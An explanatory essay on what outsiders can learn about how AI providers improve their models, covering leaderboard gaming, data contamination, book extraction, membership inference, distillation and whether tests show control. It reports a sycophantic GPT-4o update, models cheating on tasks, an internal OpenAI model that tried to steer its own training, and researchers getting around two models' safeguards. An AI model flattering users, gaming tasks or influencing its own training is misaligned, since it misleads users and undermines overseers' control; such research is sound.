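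On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled its contests from January to March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped, and the model on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers would get.

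Singh and colleagues simulated how much this helped, but they report in their summary that testing ten variants adds about 100 points and in their main text that testing twenty adds about 50. Both can't be right, since testing more variants should never help less. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. They calculated that a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in.

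The disagreement is mostly about how much scores vary between variants. LMArena's 11 points imply a random error of about 5 points per variant. Singh and colleagues' 50 points imply a spread of about 27 points, although some of the spread in their simulation comes from real differences in quality. Their experiment on the live site, in which they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, is more informative. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them, and the margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, each rating had a random error of 10 or 11 points, so 20 points for the best of 27 variants looks reasonable for models with as few votes as these copies had.

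LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the 17-point difference between the copies was statistical noise. But a provider allowed to keep the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise.

A better argument in LMArena's favour is that some of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If people prefer the higher-scoring version, then releasing it is sensible and the model deserves its higher rating. New votes can separate quality from luck, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. LMArena promised that, for providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes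 on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

For estimating a rate of improvement, the number of variants a provider tests matters less than whether that number changes. If a provider picks the best of 27 every time, each score gets roughly the same boost, which cancels out when the scores are compared. But if it tests one variant in spring and 27 in autumn, the change adds 20 points to its apparent progress. Picking the best variant adds less on a conventional benchmark with a thousand questions. If the imaginary provider trained forty equally good candidates and released the top scorer, luck would account for about three of its ten percentage points at most. The true figure would be lower because the candidates all answered the same questions, so their luck would partly coincide.

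### Practising for the test, and trying harder

Leaked questions can raise a score much more. Suppose the provider's new version is no better than the old one and would still get 60% on fresh questions, but a quarter of the benchmark was in its training data and it has memorised those answers. It then gets all of that quarter right and 60% of the rest, so the leak alone raises its score from 60% to 70%.

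Training on questions similar to those in a test can raise a model's score, even if the provider never sees the actual questions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. Still, the experiment shows that a provider can make large gains on one kind of test without making its model much better in general. The biggest companies are well placed to do this, since Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data the site generated.

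Training a model on what Arena users ask isn't necessarily cheating, since it may help the model serve those users better. But the model's Arena score doesn't measure progress in programming or medicine.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses for each answer. Most recent models can vary this amount, and Epoch uses the highest score each model achieved at any setting. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day. Pro, which uses more computing per answer, scored 3 points higher, equivalent to two and a half months of progress at the leaders' pace. Measured from o3, OpenAI's gain over the year was 14.7 points with Pro and 11.6 with the ordinary model, so customers who couldn't afford Pro got only the 11.6-point gain.

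### Hardware or better methods?

Suppose an outsider has established that the provider released the model promptly, tested one variant, kept the questions out of its training data and used the same effort both times. The rise from 60% to 70% is then real and came from training, but the outsider still has to work out why it happened.

Researchers often summarise a training run by its effective compute:

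effective compute = T × A

T is the amount of computing the provider used for training. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much the provider's methods get out of each unit of computing. If A doubles, the provider can reach the same result with half the computing.

Suppose getting from 60% to 70% takes ten times the effective compute, which is the amount of computing used (T) multiplied by the efficiency of the provider's methods (A). The provider could have used ten times as much computing with its old methods, 2.5 times as much with methods four times as efficient, or the same amount with methods ten times as efficient. In this model all three give the same score, so an outsider can't determine T and A separately, however many benchmarks they run. At most they can recover the product T × A, and only if they already know how scores depend on effective compute. If the provider published how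 much computing it had used for each version, the outsider could divide the product by T to find A.

People normally estimate efficiency as the improvement left after accounting for computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Any error in the estimate of computing therefore causes an error in the estimate of efficiency.

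They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one, so a gain of 14 points a year requires about 8.6 times as much effective compute each year. If the leading companies quadrupled their training compute annually, their methods must have become about 2.2 times as efficient each year. If they only doubled it, their methods must have become about 4.3 times as efficient. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, but there is little public data on models released since 2024. The calculation also attributes to training some gains that came from more effort per answer, so even this range is more precise than the evidence supports.

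Published estimates of the rate of improvement also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3 times a year for pretraining alone, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process. Over two years, the whole-process rates compound to about 12 times and 100 times.

There may be no clean way to divide a provider's progress between better methods and larger training runs, because some improvements pay off only in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T, the scale of training, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of the methods. If both start at 1, capability is 1. Raising only A to 10 changes nothing, raising only T to 10 increases capability to 10, and raising both increases it to 100. Better methods therefore add nothing at the smaller scale but multiply capability by ten at the larger one,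 so no single share of the hundredfold gain can be credited to them. Real training is surely less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency gains have been larger at large scales.

### Who, or what, improved the methods?

Suppose the provider publishes how much computing it uses, and outsiders learn that its methods have become four times as efficient. People or AI agents may have found the improvements. The provider may also have trained its model on the outputs of another company's better model, which is called distillation. In the published figures, distillation can look like a much better training method, because the provider reaches a high score with little computing of its own after the other company did the original research.

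Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a mixture of three inputs: human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI agents that do research. Under their assumptions, growth in total effort is the average of the growth in each input, weighted by how much the company spends on it:

growth in effort = (share × growth) for people + (share × growth) for experiments + (share × growth) for AI agents

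An outsider would need six numbers to fill this in, and can find only rough versions of a few. Total staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but that includes salespeople and lawyers. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This shows how OpenAI divided its computing, but not how much it spends on hardware compared with salaries. The paper lists "No data available" under existing data for the computing that AI agents use in research.

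Providers publish some information, but it can be incomplete. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it rose from, say, 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a lot from one disclosed figure. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's disclosure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If each line is as good and as concise as it used to be, he argues, then under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and Anthropic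 itself thought the eightfold figure overstated the gain in productivity. A researcher who produces twice as much may also still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. Sarma and colleagues consider outsiders' attempts to infer automation from indirect signals "far less reliable" than monitoring inside the companies, which seems right.

The table sets out which extra fact would separate explanations that otherwise look the same from outside.

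| What outsiders know | Explanations that fit | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The index score rose 7.5 points between launches a year apart | Progress slowed, or the provider waited longer to release | The date each model finished training |
| The benchmark score rose from 60% to 70% | Ten times the hardware, or 2.5 times the hardware and methods four times as efficient | The computing used to train each version |
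| Methods became four times as efficient | People did more of the research, or AI agents did | Research staffing and agents' computing over time, plus evidence of what each contributed |
| Methods became four times as efficient | The provider's own research, or another company's outputs | Where the training data came from |

Disclosure alone would not settle the third row. If a company doubled both its research staff and its use of AI agents, outsiders with its full accounts still could not tell whether the staff or the agents found the improvements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A company that has neither run such experiments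 nor asked its managers may not know why its own models are improving.

These gaps matter when judging whether better models can speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without additional people or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra index point to raise research productivity by about 15%. They think the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff is probably too high, but even that gain, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, comes to about 9% a point, which is below the 15% required.

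But the 15% threshold is based on efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, the highest estimate the authors list, and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the condition is met. If the use of AI agents has made research effort grow much faster than threefold, the threshold goes back up. The authors call their calculation very rough and expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising. Outsiders don't have the numbers to tell which side of the threshold a company is on.

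### Trends across many companies

Outside estimates are more reliable when they cover the whole industry. A company that delays a launch or picks a variant that scored well by chance moves only one or two points on the graph. A trend across many companies' models would change only if many of them changed their habits in the same direction at about the same time. They might all begin holding back their best models, for example, but that is much less likely than one company doing it.

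Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted later results. It used four measures: the index, METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML. On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This finding held across four ways of preparing the data. One of them corrects for launch frequency, since more frequent launches can make progress look faster.

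The acceleration was almost certainly real on these measures, and outsiders established it without anyone's internal records. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses such trends to estimate how fast the industry's methods are improving, and its results agree with earlier work. The exact speed is less certain, because several other curves predicted nearly as well. The date of the acceleration is also less certain, because an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put a 90% speedup in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

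The cause is harder to identify, even at this scale. Over the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, train models to reason at length and use more computing for each answer, and a trend line can't show how much each change contributed. The speedup may also be narrower than it looks, since the three measures that show it focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suspects that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

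## Can a model's answers reveal what it was trained on?

New training data is one of the causes of improvement that benchmark trends can't isolate. Models sometimes repeat parts of that data in their answers, where outsiders can look for them. The best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word.

### Reproducing a book

The length of a match matters because short matches happen by chance. Any competent model will eventually write "at the end of the day", whatever books it was trained on. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Even if a model gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time, and the chance is far lower for unfamiliar prose.

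Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

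Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing word for word made up 43% of the Harry Potter book, and passages with at least a 1% chance made up 91%. But most of the models tested had memorised little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 1% chance made up only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

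To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the procedure on books published after Llama's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one novel, even the most likely of about 62,000 passages had less than one chance in a quadrillion of being reproduced.

They also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were quotations from the Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which appear on many websites. A verbatim match therefore shows that the training data contained the passage, but not which source it came from.

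These calculations use the model's probabilities, which the makers of closed models mostly keep to themselves. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, worked from text alone. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for the next part, and kept asking. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. These were their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

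| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the researchers used a novel that came out in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

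Looser standards produce higher numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of every excerpt, asked for the full text 100 times, and pooled the matches. Cooper objects that the researchers counted any five matching words in a row, and that the summaries had supplied many of the names and phrases. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* when they fine-tuned it on made-up stories instead of real books.

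Cooper co-wrote both book studies above and so isn't a neutral judge. But the researchers never ran their procedure on a book the models couldn't have seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. Some of the passages they found are hundreds of words long, and those are still strong evidence.

Someone trying to explain a model's progress would care more about the tasks used in the later stages of training than about novels. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered some of these tasks from open models in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They supplied only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question and an answer. Many of these were close copies of training examples. One reproduced a mathematics problem and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. The researchers estimate that, because of such small differences, comparing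 the wording alone would have missed at least nine in ten of the copies.

Researchers could recognise the copies because the models' developers had published the training data. The method doesn't directly work on closed models, because their users normally can't control the markers it relies on. Even if Claude repeated one of its training tasks, an outsider would have nothing to compare it with.

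### Planting a text

People who publish their own material can prepare evidence in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set out the logic. A newspaper, for example, could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, draw one by lot, and hide it in the code of a web page, where only a program collecting data would pick it up. It keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings:

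loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the string, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A low loss means the model predicted the string well.

If the published string has the lowest loss of all 1,000, either the training data contained it or its rank is an unlikely coincidence. Because the draw was random, a model trained without the published string would rank it first only one time in 1,000. More generally, the chance that such a model ranks it in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. The newspaper can calculate this without knowing anything about how the provider trained the model.

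This guarantee requires that the string be drawn truly at random and not influence anything else that people publish. It also covers only one test. A publisher that planted separate strings on 200 sites and tested them all would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The one-in-1,000 figure isn't the probability that the provider is innocent, which also depends on how likely the provider was to use the page.

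The newspaper also needs the model's probabilities, which many providers don't return. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, adapted the idea so that it needs only text. They drew 250 pairs of ordinary words at random, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and had GPT-5 lightly edit 1,000 benchmark questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. After fine-tuning a model on the edited questions, they had it write 20,000 questions and checked whether the words in the chosen pairs appeared together more often than those in other pairs.

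The reasoning is the same as for the random strings. If a tenth of all possible pairs appear together unusually often in the model's output, about 25 of the 250 chosen pairs should do so by chance. Finding 45 would be very hard to explain unless the model had learned from the edited questions. The test detected the marked data in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs, while the best earlier method that worked from text alone detected it in 36.

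Benchmark makers could mark their questions this way before release and later test whether a provider had trained on them. That would check one explanation for the imaginary provider's rise from 60% to 70%. But Huang and colleagues used small models and fine-tuned them by making three passes over the marked questions. The signal was still detectable when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data, but a benchmark is a far smaller share of a leading model's training data.

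### Guessing from the loss

Most authors never planted anything in their work, but they can still try to find out whether a provider used it through membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. The simplest version flags any text with a low loss. It makes many mistakes because some texts are easy for every model to predict. For example, a list of the months has a low loss whether or not a particular copy was in the training data.

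Better versions allow for this by training reference models, some with the text and some without, and comparing how likely the observed loss is in each group:

score = P(this loss, if the model trained on the text) / P(this loss, if it did not)

Training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers worked without reference models, and their methods often did no better than guessing. It wasn't clear whether the methods failed because they lacked reference models or because the training data left too little trace to detect.

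Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights each. They measured success by the chance that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text that wasn't used, so guessing gives 0.5. In realistic conditions, where the model goes through its training data once, the best result was 0.699, and their largest model gave 0.553. The shortcuts had been partly to blame, but the traces are also faint. They are clearer when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. In one comparison, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the result from 0.620 to 0.744.

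Even a score of 0.7 is much less useful than it sounds. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues for judging these methods at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%. If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a method that scores 0.7 overall would identify only about 1% of the used texts at that rate.

An outsider can't establish the false-positive rate for a commercial model. Doing so properly would require training the same model again without the disputed text. They could instead test texts that the provider is known not to have used, but these must resemble the disputed text in every way that matters. Researchers often used articles published after the model's training data ended. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer articles describe newer events, so an older article may be easier for a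 model to predict even if it wasn't in the training data. Methods that did well in such comparisons often did little better than chance once researchers removed the difference in dates.

An author who compares a published book with its unpublished drafts can wrongly conclude that a model was trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, picking "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the published version better, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. A random string that no person reads avoids this problem, so the planted-text test can give a definite error rate, unlike ordinary membership inference.

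A provider could also contest a correct result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a plausible training log that leaves out the disputed text.

### The size of a hidden model

Output probabilities can also reveal something about a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a large table, W, to get a score for every token it knows:

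scores = W × h

The table might have 100,000 rows, one for each token, but it has only d columns, so every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of those d columns. Someone who collects more than d of these lists can stack them into a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a combination of the others. The rank stops growing at d, which is the model's width.

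In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they confirmed that two of OpenAI's older models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder to use. Outsiders can learn even less from Claude because, as Huang and colleagues note, it provides neither next-token predictions nor access to its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

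The width alone doesn't reveal how many weights a model has. A conventional model with a width of 4,096 has about 6 billion weights if it has 32 layers, and about 19 billion if it has 96. The width also doesn't reveal how much text the provider used for training, so an outsider would still lack much of what they need to estimate how much computing the training took.

### Learning from a rival's answers

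A passage can also reach a model through distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a rival's model repeats its training data in its answers, a company that trains on those answers takes in some of that data too.

People often suspect distillation when a new model's answers are written like an older model's, or when they identify it as ChatGPT. These are reasons to look further, but both have innocent explanations. People post chatbot answers all over the web, so a company that trains on web pages will pick up some by accident. Two companies may also have used the same public datasets or bought tasks from the same contractor. The name a model uses for itself also depends on its hidden instructions.

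Watermarks may eventually provide better evidence. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that models released after August 2, 2026 leave a statistical watermark in their text. In earlier research on a similar watermark, a model trained on watermarked text picked up a detectable trace even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Anthropic holds the secret key and could look for its watermark in a rival's output. Finding it would suggest that the rival's training data included text from Claude, but not that the rival had collected it on purpose.

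The copied company's query logs are better evidence of intent. They record which accounts sent which prompts, when, and how many. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for any one customer, so the pattern shows up only when someone can see thousands of accounts together. Google described an operation involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

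In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but allege that these companies evaded restrictions and broke terms of use to do it on an industrial scale, and that it formed the core of their development strategy.

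The White House had made a similar accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). That answer is harder to dismiss because the American agencies also call the technique legitimate, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

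Query logs can show that someone collected a model's answers, but an investigator would need the other company's training records to learn what it did with them. The quantities are large enough to matter. OLMo 2, an open model, used 939,000 examples in the first stage of training after pretraining. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are about 17 times as many, though they were split among several companies.

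It is much harder to tell how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Outsiders could not check any of these opinions by asking the models questions.

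### Asking the model

A model can fluently answer questions about its training without having any record to consult. Its provider may have trained it to give a particular answer, or it may be repeating what people wrote about an earlier version.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model might learn to give twice as much weight to a flat's light as to its size. The models then reported these weights accurately, and because the weights were random, they couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge. The models could describe a habit they had learned in training, but that is different from naming the examples that produced it.

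Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are sceptical of stronger claims. In some earlier studies, models had seemed able to report on their own internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well. In another test, researchers altered a model's activity directly and asked whether it detected the change. When Singh and colleagues used a misleading prompt instead, four open models often reported tampering that hadn't happened. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual but couldn't identify what it was.

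Models also make mistakes about their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a mathematics problem and asked whether adding a misleading statement would change their answer. Both predicted that it would not. When the researchers added the statement, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but it used them in only one of five attempts.

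Across the benchmark, models did better than a simple guess based on their usual behaviour, and further training improved them. But Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the trained models had special access to their own workings. Neither paper tested whether a model can recall its training data, but if a model can't reliably predict its next answer, its account of its training months earlier deserves little trust.

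### When nothing turns up

Finding no trace of a text in a model's answers is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Pythia 12B, an open model, was trained on a collection that includes the first Harry Potter book, but Cooper and colleagues could extract only 0.4% of the book from it at the 1% level. In the tests of commercial models, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show whether the later chapters are in its weights.

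A failed extraction is also weak evidence that a book wasn't used. Suppose an author thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider used her book, and that extraction works on one in ten of the books a provider has used. After a failed attempt, she should lower her estimate only to 47%. Trying membership inference as well may help, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and whether membership inference could identify it. But both tests are weak, so two failures still wouldn't establish that the book was absent from the training data.

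A negative result can mislead even when a feature is known to be present. Desyatirikov tried a published watermark test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In this test, the model copies a short text containing a number and then chooses one of four words. A watermark should tilt the choice in a way that depends on the digits just before it. The test detected no watermark in ten configurations, although it easily detected the same kind of watermark in a small open model.

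Desyatirikov then changed the open model's watermark. This kind of watermark skips sequences that have already appeared, and the new version also skipped those that appeared in the prompt. The model still marked its other text, but the test could no longer detect the watermark because the number always appeared in the prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's watermark works this way. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and an unmarked open model showed an equally large shift. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic extended the watermark to two models that Desyatirikov had used as unmarked controls. One of them then showed the same pattern, and it refused no requests.

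Finding out what a text did to the model is harder still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter book doesn't show whether the book made it better at writing, let alone at programming. A mark in a benchmark's questions could show that the imaginary provider trained on them, but not how many of its ten percentage points came from that training. Training data can even pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading it. To measure a text's effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. Hayes and colleagues could make such comparisons because their models were small, but for a leading commercial model, only the provider has the data and computers to try.

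## Why does a good test result not show that the improvement process is under control?

An outsider who can't work out how a provider made its model can still test how the model behaves, and the results are often good. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, for example, described a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. It is tempting to conclude from such a result that the companies have the making of their models well in hand. But there are three separate claims here:

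1. This version behaved well on these tests.
2. The provider controls how it makes its versions.
3. People outside the company can influence how it makes them.

A good test result directly supports the first claim, but it supports the second only weakly and gives almost no support to the third. A provider could release a model that passes every test whether it had complete control and ignored everyone outside, or had so little control that strangers could tamper with its training data.

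### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made and checked these updates. Staff tried many small adjustments separately, combined them in one model, and ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts also used the model to get a feel for it, and other staff ran safety tests. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and how they used ChatGPT, with those of other users.

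OpenAI's update of April 25, 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the experts' unease and relying on the good test results, and it launched the update.

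The new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes, though each had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

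The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn their thumbs-up. A test that counted thumbs-up would favour the model whether it had become more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they knew the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

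Users could notice the flattery immediately, but they couldn't have traced it to a reward signal. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected fairly subtle effects. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on April 29, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller one on May 2, which disclosed the new reward signal, the missing test and the experts' unease. The unease matters most for judging control because it shows that the company launched the update despite a warning, which outsiders could not have discovered by sending prompts.

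Users' ratings probably helped to make the model sycophantic, and their complaints helped to get it withdrawn. But someone who gave a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer wasn't asking for a model that flatters everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked for a log of changes and a way to defer or decline an update. That would have given users more deliberate influence, but only over which version they used.

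### What tests can show about each part of control

Tests bear differently on the four parts of control: knowing, predicting, stopping or reversing, and keeping out unauthorised influence.

A good test result is weak evidence that the provider knows what is changing its model, since many different changes could have led to the same score. OpenAI knew what had gone into the April update, but it didn't know what the changes would do together. A week later it still had only an "early assessment" that each of them may have played a part. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Five changes can be combined in 26 ways, counting any group of two or more, and ten in 1,013. OpenAI did test the combination it released, but its tests didn't measure sycophancy.

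Outsiders can learn more from tests about how well a provider predicts its results if the provider writes down what it expects before running them. Suppose the imaginary provider from earlier forecast that its autumn version would score 70%, and it did. The score would be some evidence that its staff understood what they were doing, but only because they had forecast it.

It is especially hard to predict how training will change a model's character. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It describes the existing debate as dominated by qualitative arguments. If developers still can't calculate these effects, they must rely heavily on trial and error, which catches only the faults somebody thinks to look for.

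The best evidence that a provider can stop or reverse a change is that it has done so. OpenAI's 2025 rollback replaced a faulty ChatGPT model in about a day. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. These companies can evidently stop when they decide to, but that doesn't show that they will notice every problem in time. Reversal may also get harder as models do more of the work. If a faulty model has spent a month writing training code and generating data for its successor, restoring the previous weights won't remove that code or data.

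Good test results also reveal little about unauthorised influence on training. An intruder or an employee could change the training in a way that affects the model only in situations that nobody tests. The model itself might also try to influence its training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked OpenAI to leave its outputs out of training. Such requests may be well meant, but they show that a model can try to influence a process that only people are supposed to direct. Benchmarks would not have revealed the July 2026 compromise of OpenAI's research systems either.

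### Observing a system and steering it

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has exact terms for this distinction. A system's state is the information about its past needed to predict what it will do next, given the inputs it receives. The system is observable if people can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. It is controllable if they can use the inputs to move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

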